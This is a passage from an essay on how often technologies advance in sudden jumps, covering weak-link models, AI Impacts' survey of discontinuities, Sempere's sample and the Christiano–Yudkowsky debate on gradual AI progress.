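Here *k* is the amount of capital, α sets how much extra capital adds, and *B* is what each worker would produce with one unit of capital if everyone worked perfectly. Because the qualities multiply, ten tasks each done at a quality of 0.95 leave about 60 percent of the product's value, while ten at 0.5 leave only 0.1 percent.

Suppose an engineer raises one task from 0.5 to 1. If the other nine are still at 0.5, this adds about 0.1 percent of the product's full value. If it is the last task to be improved and the other nine are already at 1, it adds 50 percent, about 500 times as much.

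But it does not put output far ahead of an exponential trend. Raising a task from 0.5 to 1 doubles output whatever state the others are in. If the engineer perfects one task a year, output doubles every year for ten years, and the tenth doubling is exactly on trend. In the factory, if the slowest machine is left until last, output stays flat for nine years and then rises a hundredfold. So complementary parts produce a clear jump only when a half-improved system is almost useless. When the system works somewhat better after each improvement, people can predict the gain.

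Kremer used the model to explain differences in income between countries. If workers are 5 percent better at each of ten tasks, output rises by 63 percent with the same capital, and by more if the better workers attract extra capital. Small differences in skill could therefore help to explain why income per person in the United States was about twenty times that of Bangladesh around 1990, after adjusting for prices. The model also fits several facts about wages and firms, though Kremer accepts that each may have other causes. None of these facts concerns a jump in technology, so while the model explains well why the last part can matter so much, it is weak evidence about how often it does for inventors.

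The Atlantic competition of 1919 is a small example from engineering. In May, before Alcock and Brown set out, Harry Hawker and Kenneth Grieve had flown about halfway to Ireland when their engine overheated and forced them down in the sea. Brown considered the fault trifling, but it ended the flight just as a vital breakage would have. Finding somewhere to take off was another problem that could have stopped everyone. Alcock and Brown's loaded Vimy might need 500 yards into the wind, but the best free strips they found near St John's in their first week of searching were about 300 yards long.

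The weakest part matters less when people can replace it or work around it. Kremer assumes that a restaurant can't use two mediocre cooks in place of one good one. But a factory with a slow machine can often buy a second slow machine, and speeding up the first one can then no longer bring a hundredfold gain. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* presents another model of national income, which includes both situations. In its model, inputs to production are complementary, so a problem anywhere in the chain can cut output substantially. But consumers can easily switch between finished goods, so national income depends disproportionately on the most productive parts of the economy.

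As in the earlier example of a machine with four parts, the last step looks small only if we ignore the work on the earlier steps. If all ten machines in the factory cost the same, replacing the last one takes a tenth of the total cost and adds 99 percent of the final output.

### Combination

A component that can go into many different products may make several of them possible at once. Suppose a product needs 20 particular components, and a share *p* of all potential components is available. If the available components are a random selection from a large set, the chance that they include all 20 is roughly *p*²⁰. That chance rises about tenfold, from 1.2 percent to 12.2 percent, when availability rises from 80 to 90 percent.

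The effect is weaker for simpler products. Out of 10,000 possible products of each kind, the expected number that people could make is:

| Share of components available | Products with 5 components | Products with 20 components |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 313 | fewer than 1 |
| 80% | 3,277 | 115 |
| 90% | 5,905 | 1,216 |
| 95% | 7,738 | 3,585 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Fink, Reeves and colleagues derive a closely related rule in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016). They define a component's usefulness as the number of products one can make with it minus the number one can make without it. Averaged over every possible selection of other components, a component's usefulness in products with *s* parts grows roughly as *n* to the power *s* − 1, where *n* is the number of components in hand and is much larger than *s*. The power is *s* − 1 because the component itself is one of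 the *s* parts.

#### A check with recipes

They applied the rule to 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients. A kitchen with only the first third of the ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, can make 597 of the recipes, or about 1 percent. If every recipe had 20 ingredients, the simple rule would predict that the kitchen could make fewer than one in three billion.

The difference comes from short recipes. On average, each extra ingredient cut the share of recipes that survived by a factor of about three, as expected when a kitchen keeps a third of its ingredients. But recipes vary greatly in length, and short ones are more likely to survive. Recipes with cocoa have 7.2 ingredients on average in the full kitchen, while none of those that survive in the small kitchen has more than five.

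Putting the average length into the rule therefore gives bad predictions. For a cocoa recipe of average length, the chance that a kitchen with cocoa has everything else is about 0.1 percent, but 1.9 percent of the cocoa recipes could be made. An accurate prediction requires applying the rule separately to products of each length and adding up the results.

Fink and colleagues prove mathematically that their rule is true on average, so the recipes only test how well it forecasts from one particular kitchen. Using only the small kitchen, where cocoa appears in 89 recipes and cayenne in 43, the researchers predicted 1,485 cocoa recipes and 3,569 cayenne recipes in the full one. The actual numbers were 4,801 and 7,950. Both forecasts were too low by a factor of two or three, but the researchers correctly predicted that cayenne would overtake cocoa. Cayenne tends to appear in longer recipes, so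 it gains more as other ingredients are added.

#### Fast growth without a jump

The tenfold rise between 80 and 90 percent is rarely a jump caused by one component. If 800 of 1,000 components are available, the next one increases the number of 20-part products by only about 2.5 percent, and the tenfold rise takes 100 new components. In the full kitchen, cayenne is in about one recipe in seven, so adding it last would increase the number of recipes by about 16 percent.

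Combining components mostly turns steady growth in the number of components into much faster growth in the number of products. It causes a jump if many components arrive together, perhaps because a country opens its ports to trade. It can also cause a jump if nearly every product needs the same component and that component is the last one missing.

A component can also become useful long after someone acquires it. Fink and colleagues compare two children choosing bricks from a toy fire-station set. One takes firefighters and hats, which make simple toys immediately. The other takes wheels and axles, which are useless at first but later make fire engines. In the recipe data, choosing ingredients for their immediate use gave about twice as many recipes early on, but planning ahead gave about twice as many later. In the data on software tools, choosing for immediate use led about tenfold at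 first but later fell behind. Someone who saw only the finished fire engine might credit the last brick added and overlook the wheels acquired earlier.

The calculation counts every product equally, although thousands of new recipes may be worth less than one new vaccine. It also starts from a complete recipe book, but in practice people have to discover which combinations work, even when they have all the ingredients. The missing ingredient also matters much less than the rule suggests if cooks can substitute one spice for another.

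Here too, leaving out earlier work exaggerates the productivity of the later components. If all components cost the same and every product needs 20 of them, the first 80 percent of the spending makes only 1.2 percent of the products possible. The last 20 percent adds the other 98.8 percent, over 300 times as much per unit of money, but those products depend just as much on the earlier components. Unlike the earlier parts of a single machine, these components may have paid for themselves in other uses, in which case nobody had to finance them for the sake of the final gain.

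### Opening something already built

A step can also be easy because someone or something has already done the hard part. Grace's *Discontinuous paths* gives the hypothetical example of an advanced civilisation that keeps its nanotechnology (technology that works at the scale of molecules) locked up nearby. People outside gradually improve their lock-picking tools, but for years this gets them no nanotechnology. Then a slightly better tool opens the lock and gives them access to all of it.

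The effort goes into opening the vault's lock, but the gain depends on what is inside. A slightly better lock pick could release a weak technology or an overwhelming one. Tracking the progress of lock picks might help people estimate when the lock would open, but it would not help them predict which technology they would find. People could at least measure the speed of aeroplanes before any had the range to cross the Atlantic, but they would need some other way to learn what the vault contains.

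Grace's main concern in the post is brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would copy the workings of a human brain into a computer. Researchers would need to scan the brain in enough detail and run the copy, but not design a mind. Grace describes this as, in effect, stealing the technology, and considers it an unusual exception to the generally smooth progress of technology. A weaker version is common in ordinary research. For example, the chemists who followed up the first ceramic superconductor were exploring a family of materials whose properties nature had already fixed.

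This mechanism leaves out more earlier work than the other three. The lock-pickers contributed nothing to the nanotechnology, and the total effort, including the other civilisation's research, was probably enormous. That research matters to someone asking whether advanced technology is easy to invent, but hardly matters to the lock-pickers' neighbours, who want to know how soon the lock-pickers could have the technology.

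This mechanism only works when something already finished is within reach, which may be rare. The lock must also give access to everything or nothing. If the vault consisted of a thousand boxes with locks of varying difficulty, better tools would release the contents gradually. Brain emulation might also advance gradually if researchers could first run useful copies of simpler brains, or rough copies of human ones. Even after the vault was opened, the stolen machines might still be unusable if they needed a fuel that nobody outside could make.

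## Reasons to expect gradual progress

Thresholds, missing parts and locked vaults explain how an easy step could unlock a great capability, but not how often this happens. Gradualism is the view that easy steps rarely unlock great capabilities, though progress may still be fast. Gradualists think that great capabilities usually take a lot of work, and that people usually see worse versions of a technology before one that matters.

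### First versions are poor

A precursor is an earlier, worse version of a technology that gives people warning of the later one. If nearly every technology starts with a poor version, a new ability is unlikely to change much on the day it appears.

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) describes four patterns he noticed while studying past technologies at AI Impacts. One is that first versions almost always have very little practical value. For example, the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough penicillin to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

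Korzekwa's explanation is that engineers reach a milestone sooner if they improve only the properties it requires and let the others get worse. For example, a bomber that no longer has to carry bombs can carry more fuel. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser with a simple design, while his competitors worked on designs that had clearer uses but were much harder to get right.

Even a poor first version of a technology can far exceed the previous record on a metric. Alcock and Brown's aeroplane was hundreds of years ahead of the liners in speed, but it carried only two men and landed in a bog, so nobody could have run a passenger service with it. Korzekwa's pattern is therefore evidence against sudden gains in what people can do, but only very weak evidence against sudden jumps in records.

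New technologies also tend to improve quickly after their poor start. Sailing ships took about 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in under 40. Korzekwa suggests that a first version leaves out many easy improvements, and that people learn faster once they have something to build and use. He considers this pattern less robust than the poor start, because computer hardware kept improving at a remarkably smooth rate through several changes of underlying technology.

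A precursor gives less warning when the technology improves quickly. For example, surgeons were using lasers successfully on eyes within 18 months of the first laser. A poor first version is a useful warning only if the people who need it can prepare before a better one arrives.

Korzekwa also found that rapid progress usually comes before a famous advance as well as after it. Intense electrical lamps and explosive flashes preceded the laser, and a drug known as a "magic bullet" preceded penicillin. He was often surprised that this earlier progress greatly reduced the size of a supposed jump, or removed it. But one explanation he offers is that technology in general sped up enormously between 1700 and about 1950, so almost any advance from that period would follow unusually fast progress.

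His remaining pattern is that experts tend to disagree about which methods will work until one of them does. The team behind the 1858 Atlantic cable disagreed about how signals travel along very long wires, and that disagreement eventually led to the cable's failure. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to work. People outside a field therefore can't count on its experts to warn them which step will matter.

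#### How far to trust the patterns

Korzekwa presents this as an overall impression and puts the chance that at least one of the four patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 percent. If each were equally likely to be mostly wrong, independently of the others, that chance would be about 16 percent per pattern, so his estimate is compatible with fair confidence in any one of them.

His examples mostly come from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps, and AI Impacts paid most attention to those with clear metrics. This selection could distort the patterns. But if people tend to suggest technologies that arrived dramatically, the first versions in the sample should be unusually good, so the finding that first versions were poor may hold despite the bias.

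The clearest exception Korzekwa knows of is the atomic bomb. Its materials were so scarce, and the need for a usable weapon so urgent, that the project had good reason to solve many practical problems before testing anything. Without those constraints, he thinks, it would probably have been easier to start with a crude test device that was useless as a weapon. Poor first versions may therefore depend on having enough time and materials for early trials. Korzekwa applies the same reasoning to AI, where the first version of an important new capability might already be dangerous if it came from, for example, a multi-billion-dollar state effort.

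#### Whether physics cares about precedent

In an online chat about technology forecasting with Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others in September and October 2021, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger said he could not see what physical mechanism would make first versions of technologies poor in general. He argued that the power of the first nuclear weapon depended on how chain reactions work, so a list of disappointing steam engines and telescopes would not have helped anyone estimate it. He compared relying on such a list to walking into a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

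Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can reasonably rely on a regularity before they know what causes it. Suppose a random sentence generator produces the claim that Alice, a real person you know nothing about, has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. The claim is probably false, since few people have one. It becomes likely if you then learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween. Shah accepts that "entirely new physics" would similarly be a reason to expect a bomb to depart from the usual pattern.

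Shah's rule seems better because it covers both people who know nothing about a technology and people who know a lot. But it also means that the historical pattern is the weakest evidence when a technology works on a new principle, and those cases worry people most. Shah and Bensinger ended up disagreeing mainly about whether human-level AI would work on a new principle.

### People find cheap large gains early

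In the same chat, Christiano gave two reasons why small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. The first is that most things take a lot of work, which he considers a strong empirical fact about technology. The second is that larger returns generally draw more workers, which he considers a slightly weaker fact about how people behave. If both are true, few large gains can be made with little work, and somebody has probably already found those.

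Christiano applies this to the Wright brothers. Their aeroplane had to become much better before it was important, so few people were working on the problem and two brothers could solve it first. On his account, by the time aeroplanes mattered, aviation would have become an industry, and two brothers could no longer expect to leap ahead of it.

Having more researchers in a field could greatly reduce the chance that an easy idea goes unfound. If each researcher has a 1 percent chance of finding the idea in any given year, the chance that nobody finds it that year is 95 percent in a field of five researchers and about 0.004 percent in a field of 1,000.

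The calculation assumes that the researchers search independently. If they all learned from the same textbooks and avoid the same area because it looks unpromising, a thousand may do little better than five. Physicists studied superconductors for 75 years before anyone found the right family of ceramics.

#### Yudkowsky's secrets

Yudkowsky agrees that things often take a lot of work, but thinks gradualists need further premises. For a technology such as advanced AI, they would need to show that it costs something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that the $10 billion will already buy a large share of the benefit. In his experience, a result sometimes takes 20 or even 200 people, core research teams often work badly above about 50, and there is not always a predecessor that could do much of the same job.

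The participants discussed part of this disagreement in terms of "secrets", an idea from the investor Peter Thiel. A secret is important information that is undiscovered or known to few people, and that gives an edge to anyone who has it. Yudkowsky thinks important secrets can stay undiscovered even when they would be very valuable. Bensinger added that this can happen even in a perfectly efficient market, because investors pay people to pursue returns they can foresee, and nobody can foresee the return on an unknown fact of physics.

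This is a good reply to Christiano's claim about workers but a much weaker reply to his claim about work, since a newly discovered fact may still need years of engineering before anyone can use it.

#### Cheat codes and well-designed games

Bensinger contrasted a world of cheat codes with a world like a well-designed game. In the first, somebody finds a trick that makes them emperor, and they rule until everyone else learns it. Life is then normal for perhaps 50 years, until the next trick. In the second, players can gain small advantages. A character at level 100 easily beats one at level 1, but no single level gives a player overwhelming power over those one level below.

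Bensinger guessed that everyone in the discussion would agree that human history looks more like the well-designed game. That is a big concession from someone on Yudkowsky's side. But failing to find a cheat code doesn't show that the game has none, and Bensinger thinks the rise of human intelligence may have been one.

Holden Karnofsky, another participant, asked how to hold this view without becoming credulous. If he gave a huge jump more than a 5 percent chance merely because physics might allow it, he did not see how to avoid giving the same chance to countless startups with equally plausible plans to transform their industries. Thiel had invested in many startups working on physical technologies, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to its original vision. This evidence is informal, but unlike lists of famous inventions, it includes failures.

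Yudkowsky tried to test gradualism on people instead of machines. He argued that a gradualist should have expected Steve Jobs to find a successor at Apple who was 90 percent as good, given how much money the company could offer. He believed, from second-hand information, that Jobs had looked for one and failed. Another participant pointed out that Apple's share price seemed very healthy.

Carl Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain why people like Steve Jobs are scarce. If one person in a hundred is good enough on each of four unrelated traits, only one in a hundred million is good enough on all four. Small differences between candidates are also worth more at large companies. Shulman expected leading technology to be months to a few years ahead of its followers, based on data on innovation and market shares. The example of Jobs is therefore a poor test of whether technology advances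 gradually. Christiano thought the records of other technologies, and of AI itself, were much closer comparisons.

### Improvements average out

Researchers at Google DeepMind, an AI company, have built a similar argument into their safety plans. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs.

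They make no such assumption about calendar time. AI systems may come to do much of AI research, and research effort could then rise abruptly, raising capabilities with it. Approximate continuity restricts only the capability gained per unit of difficulty. In the earlier pump example, hiring 600 engineers would be compatible with it, but finding a blade shape that made each engineer 60 times as productive would not.

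The assumption of gradual progress matters because it lets a developer test safety methods on current systems and expect to learn something about how they will work on the next ones. If progress speeds up, the developer will have fewer months to prepare for each step. But Shah and colleagues expect AI systems to do much of the safety work too, so the amount of safety work done per step need not fall. This is reassuring only if developers assign AI labour to safety and the work does not have to wait for slower human decisions.

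#### Ten equal parts

Their main conceptual argument is that when thousands of researchers pursue one aim, the work divides into many subproblems, and a jump in one often produces no jump overall.

Suppose a result has ten equal parts, and one suddenly becomes ten times better. If the parts add up, like the output of ten mines that each produce one tonne a day, the total rises from 10 tonnes a day to 19, a factor of 1.9. If the parts are successive stages of one job, each taking an hour, the job takes 9 hours and 6 minutes instead of 10 hours, which is about 1.1 times as fast.

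How much the whole gains depends on how people combine the parts:

| Improvement in one part | Ten parts that add up | Ten successive stages | Everyone switches to the improved part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.1 times | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 times | 1.10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10.9 times | 1.11 times | 100 times |

Successive stages protect very well against jumps. If a job has ten one-hour stages and one of them is cut to no time, the job still takes nine hours. Parts that add up protect only against moderate jumps. If one of ten equal mines increased its output a hundredfold, total output would still rise by a factor of almost 11.

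The argument that jumps average out across alternatives has a gap, because they average out only while people keep using the worse alternatives. If a better drill raised output tenfold at one of ten mines, the other nine would buy the drill, and total output would eventually rise tenfold too. Buying and installing equipment takes time, which would smooth the rise, but people can copy software almost at once.

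#### When averaging fails

Averaging also reduces the effect of chance. Suppose that each part's yearly gain varies with a standard deviation of σ, a measure of how far it typically strays from its average. For *n* equally important parts, the average gain has a standard deviation of:

σ × √(1/*n* + *ρ*(1 − 1/*n*))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the gains of any two parts, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. With unrelated gains, ten parts reduce the variation to 0.32σ and a hundred reduce it to 0.1σ. With a correlation of 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.74σ and 0.71σ, respectively. Dividing the work more finely therefore does little to reduce the variation if the same ideas improve many parts at once.

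Shah and colleagues claim only that progress on different subproblems is at least partly independent, which is plausible. But a general method, such as a better way of training every kind of AI system, could affect most subproblems together. Averaging across subproblems also does little to smooth progress if most gains are tiny and a few are enormous, since a single gain can then make up most of the total.

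Some people who expect gradual progress accept that there will be surprises. They assume only that these will not be too large, too frequent or too general, which is a much weaker assumption than smooth progress on every test. After a moderate jump, a system may still be too unreliable to carry out the complex plans required for the harms that concern them most. A jump in one narrow ability will probably leave other abilities as bottlenecks. If surprises are also rare, a developer can make an emergency effort to deal with each one.

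A new approach to AI could undermine even this weaker assumption, because it might bring new subproblems and a different rate of progress. Shah and colleagues say they would then have to rethink their safety approach anyway. They find thresholds the most compelling of the specific arguments for future jumps, but expect thresholds to have little effect, since other technologies have them too and jumps are still rare. That reply depends on how rare jumps are and on whether AI has more important thresholds than other technologies.

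### Where a crowded field ends

Christiano expects smooth progress in crowded fields and allows for jumps in small ones, but this prediction depends on how the field is defined. When the Wright brothers flew, few people were working on heavier-than-air machines, while many more were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships. After any jump, a gradualist could define the field narrowly as work on the winning idea and declare it uncrowded. A startup that overtakes large companies would then never count against gradualism, because hardly anyone else was working on its particular problem.

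One way to prevent this is to define the field as everyone trying to improve the metric. For the fastest Atlantic crossing, that includes both shipping companies and aviators. Gradualism then allows jumps within subfields, as long as the metric for the whole field improves smoothly. But under this rule the 1919 flight counts against gradualism, because it was a jump in a crowded field where liner companies had competed over speed for decades.

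Christiano thinks that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice the new approach until it overtakes the old one. In a large field, people usually notice and invest well before then, so an observer can plot the progress of both approaches as smooth curves and estimate when they will cross. Aeroplanes more or less fit this description, since anyone could have followed their growing range. Christiano concedes that a private project may put in something like 20 person-years before it announces anything. Outsiders then see a jump, although insiders have seen steady progress.

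Smooth progress might also cause crowding, rather than result from it. A field with many small, profitable improvements can employ many people, while a field with a few very large ones may have work for only a few exceptional researchers. In that case, crowding is evidence that progress so far has come in small improvements, but weaker evidence that no large gain remains.

### Metrics chosen afterwards

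Nearly every innovation looks smooth on some metric. Early nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive force, and the first Atlantic telegraph was slower than a ship for a long enough message. Progress can also look smooth on a short enough time scale. If an AI system improved itself a thousand times in one day, a later historian could chart the thousand versions and find only small steps. If a smooth trend on any metric and any time scale counts as gradual progress, the claim that progress is gradual cannot be wrong and so predicts nothing.

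Its opponents can do the same in reverse, by searching for a metric that jumped, such as the telegraph's speed for short messages.

Christiano limits his claim to metrics that people care about or track, which helps if they were tracking the metric beforehand. Shah and colleagues recognise a similar problem in AI. When a system suddenly succeeds at a task, researchers can sometimes find a finer-grained score that had been rising all along. But they may think of this score only after the jump, and users care whether the system can do the task.

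### What would refute gradualism

Gradualists claim that jumps are unusual, so refuting them would take a long series of jumps, not just one. Both sides would first have to agree on which fields, metrics and period to examine, and on how large a gain counts as a jump.

Suppose a gradualist expects a jump in 10 percent of fields, and an opponent expects one in 30 percent. They pick ten fields without knowing their histories. If exactly one field had a jump, that result is about three times as likely if the gradualist is right. If two did, the result doesn't favour either view much. If three did, it is nearly five times as likely if the opponent is right. A sample of ten fields can therefore shift a reasonable person's view, but it can't settle the question.

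Different evidence would count against each argument for gradualism. If large fields had as many jumps as small ones, Christiano would be wrong that having more people in a field makes progress smoother, though most things might still take a lot of work. In the 2021 chat, he predicted that progress in machine learning would become less jumpy as the field grew. Approximate continuity would be wrong if general capabilities leapt without a matching rise in computing power, data or research effort. Outsiders would find that hard to check because they would need to know how much of each a developer had used.

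The most damaging single case against gradual progress would be a small, cheap project that overtook a well-funded field on something everyone valued, without a worse version having come first. Christiano does not rule this out even for AI, and has put the chance of the kind of sudden takeoff Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He has also suggested that he and Yudkowsky may see much the same pattern in the history of technology, which he calls "pretty smooth" and Yudkowsky calls "pretty lumpy".

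## How often technologies have jumped

Gradualists and their opponents disagree partly about the base rate of jumps, meaning the share of past cases in a given class in which a jump happened. One pair of researchers concluded that nobody had shown a statistically reliable jump in performance. Another group found a large jump in about a third of the trends it examined, and others found that most progress comes in sudden steps. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers chose their technologies differently and counted different things.

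### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas, including building heights and particle accelerator energies. It counted an advance as a discontinuity if it was at least ten years ahead of the past trend.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
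| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of the 38 trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Just over half the trends had a jump of some kind, but only 20 of the 88 jumps were robust. The other 68 were in trends so noisy, short or sparse that even a large gap between a new record and the best-guess curve did not mean much.

A single event can cause jumps in several trends, so AI Impacts also counted events and found 63. Ten of them produced a robust jump of more than a century: the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt (about 2650 BC), the *Great Eastern*, the Atlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, the Paris Gun, the non-stop Atlantic flight of 1919, the George Washington Bridge in New York, the atomic bomb, the intercontinental missile of 1957 and the superconductor of 1987. Another five produced robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years,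 and the other 48 produced only unclear jumps. Grace expects the list of ten to contain some mistakes, but would be surprised if further work added or removed more than three events.

Ten events account for 14 jumps because some broke several records. The pyramid broke records on three overlapping measures of height, the *Great Eastern* on two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight on crossing speeds for both passengers and weapons. The 12 trends with a large robust jump therefore come from nine of the 21 areas. The share with such a jump is 43 percent when counted by area and 32 percent when counted by trend.

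The average trend had a large robust jump in about 0.1 percent of its years. This figure is the average of the trends' individual rates, so a short series counts as much as a long one. Dividing all the jumps by all the years of data gives about 0.02 percent. For example, suppose one trend has a jump in 100 years of data and another has a jump in 5,000 years. Their rates are 1 percent and 0.02 percent, which average 0.51 percent, but two jumps in 5,100 years is 0.04 percent. The overall figure of 0.02 percent depends heavily on how many thousands of years of poor ancient data a researcher includes.

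Even 0.1 percent a year is too low for these trends in the modern period. All the events except the pyramid happened after 1800, and those later events account for 11 of the 14 jumps. If every trend had run from 1800 to 2020, that would be 11 jumps in 8,360 years of data, or 0.13 percent a year. Many of the trends covered a much shorter period, so the true rate was higher. But jumps do not seem to have become more common since 1800. Grace notes that seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps had happened by 1960.

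On average, large robust jumps accounted for 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend but 14 percent of its total progress.

### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggested examples of technological jumps by asking people on Facebook and Quora, talking to acquaintances and offering a bounty. Discover magazine reported that the bounty paid between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. The researchers also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt rises. They kept the cases for which they could find data, and about fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. AI Impacts describes the resulting sample as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities.

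This kind of selection can greatly inflate a rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 trends contain a large jump, a base rate of 5 percent. People suggest 20 of those 50, along with 40 trends that sound dramatic but contain no large jump. A researcher who examines all 60 suggestions will find a large jump in a third of them, even if every trend is measured perfectly.

AI Impacts therefore treats its 32 percent as a rough upper bound for similar trends. The true share could be higher, because the researchers may have missed some jumps. They examined some trends for only part of their history, and poor data can hide real jumps as well as create false ones.

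The people making suggestions were also bad at spotting jumps. Many of the famous inventions they proposed, including penicillin and the cotton gin, produced no robust discontinuity in the metrics that AI Impacts checked, while the researchers found many jumps where they were not particularly looking. Grace had taken the shortage of good suggestions as a sign that jumps were very rare, and now thinks they are somewhat more common. If suggestions are a poor guide to where jumps occur, the sample may also be closer to an ordinary one than the use of a bounty implies. However, some of the extra jumps came from a more systematic method that picks up unremarkable gaps in noisy data.

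### Why features jumped more than performance

Jumps were concentrated in one kind of metric. AI Impacts separated trends in products, such as ships, from trends in basic physical quantities, such as particle energy. It also separated features from measures of performance.

| Kind of metric | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps per trend | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
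| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Trade-offs like those behind the Paris Gun may explain part of the difference. Size is also especially easy to buy, because someone with enough money can order a ship or tower far bigger than any before it without first making a discovery. Trends in the size of objects had more than five jumps each, compared with about two for the average trend. Improving a product's overall performance is harder because several properties have to improve together.

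The data exaggerate the difference between features and performance, though, because much of it comes from a handful of closely related trends. The four measures of structure height and the two measures of British warship size together account for at least 37 of the 88 jumps. All 17 of the warship jumps disappear when measured against a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warship data better.

Features are also easier to measure. Only three of the 38 trends tracked value after costs, and their data were so poor that AI Impacts could easily have missed a jump. There were also only six performance trends. If 30 percent of all performance trends contained a large jump, a random sample of six would still have none about 12 percent of the time.

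### Jumps and changes of growth rate

Of the 38 trends, 15 had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of those 15, a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, when the 1987 superconductor broke the temperature record, the average pace of improvement rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvins a year. Grace concludes that further fast progress is much more likely after a jump.

The 14 out of 15 figure is not enough to support this conclusion. It measures how often a change of pace came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump wants to know how likely it is to come with a change of pace. Of the 20 trends with any jump, 14 had one that coincided with a sharp change of pace, but those 20 trends had 88 jumps in total. If each of the 14 had only one jump that marked a change of pace, the chance for any given jump would be 16 percent. The real figure could be higher, since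 some trends may have had several such jumps.

Part of the link also comes from the measuring method, because AI Impacts keeps using the old growth rate for the first points of a fast period. Suppose a metric has been rising by one unit a year and suddenly starts rising by 15 units a year. After one year at the new rate, the record is 15 units higher, which would have taken 15 years at the old rate. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 14 years, although only the growth rate changed.

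The faster pace does not always last either. Starting with the Pyramid of Djoser, five record-breaking pyramids raised the height record from 62.5 metres to 146.5 metres in about a century. People then built nothing taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He judged, mostly from Wikipedia's entry on each technology, whether its progress had included a discontinuity. He thought that 19 had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called the discontinuity big in 12 technologies, or 24 percent of the 50, including printing, aviation, radar, transistors and aluminium production. The technologies without an apparent jump included condoms, roller coasters, telephones and the internal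 combustion engine.

Sempere then assumed that a more thorough investigation would confirm only a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That leaves about four, or 8 percent, which he rounds to 10 percent. A little evidence supports a discount of this size. AI Impacts had investigated seven of the technologies he called big jumps and found a large robust jump in three. At that rate, about five of the 12 would be confirmed.

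Sempere suspects that requiring a jump to be robust excludes real jumps that lack good data. His example is printing, which he counts as a jump and AI Impacts does not. Book prices in England fell steeply after the printing press arrived, but they had fallen about as steeply shortly before, apparently because paper replaced parchment. AI Impacts therefore could not tell whether the later fall was unusual. That is a reasonable conclusion about prices, but prices are limited evidence of whether printing changed what people could do.

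The sample is better than a list of suggestions, but it is not neutral. Wikipedia's editors probably gave more space to technologies that changed the world, some of which are famous because they jumped. Sempere also worries that his interest in discontinuities made him too ready to see them. Most of his categories are also broad; aviation, for example, includes speed, range, altitude, cost and safety. If five such metrics each had an independent 5 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one would be 23 percent. The rate for a single metric should therefore be lower than for a whole technology.

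Sempere estimated the yearly chance of a big jump from 11 cases, leaving out printing, whose jump in 1450 came four centuries before the next one on his list. He counted the years to each jump from 1750, or from the beginning of the technology if that was later. The average was 88 years, so he put the chance at about 1 percent a year for a technology that has a jump at some point. Multiplying this by his 10 percent chance that a technology has a jump at all gives 0.1 percent a year for an arbitrary technology. This matches AI Impacts' average, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the two figures count different things. The 88-year average also leaves out technologies whose jump is still to come, and including their longer waits would lower the yearly rate.

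### Steps and smooth curves in innovation research

Management researchers had been arguing about discontinuities for decades before these surveys. In 1986 Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson described technological progress as long eras of small improvements, broken by occasional sudden shifts. Their examples, in that work and a 1990 paper, came from the cement, glass, airline and minicomputer industries. Park and Magee (2016) explain in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling* that, in this tradition, a discontinuity offers such an advantage in price or performance that no improvement in scale, efficiency or design can keep the older technology competitive. This definition describes the effect on competitors but doesn't specify how many years ahead of trend the innovation must be. A few industries chosen as illustrations also can't provide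 a base rate.

#### Steps and waits

In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets. Performance improved in steps, with little improvement between them. Many managers had expected each technology to follow a single S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again.

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, extended this work to 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, using the attribute that mattered most to buyers. They tried to predict each technology's last five years. A model that alternates sudden steps with flat waiting periods predicted those years better than the traditional smooth curves did.

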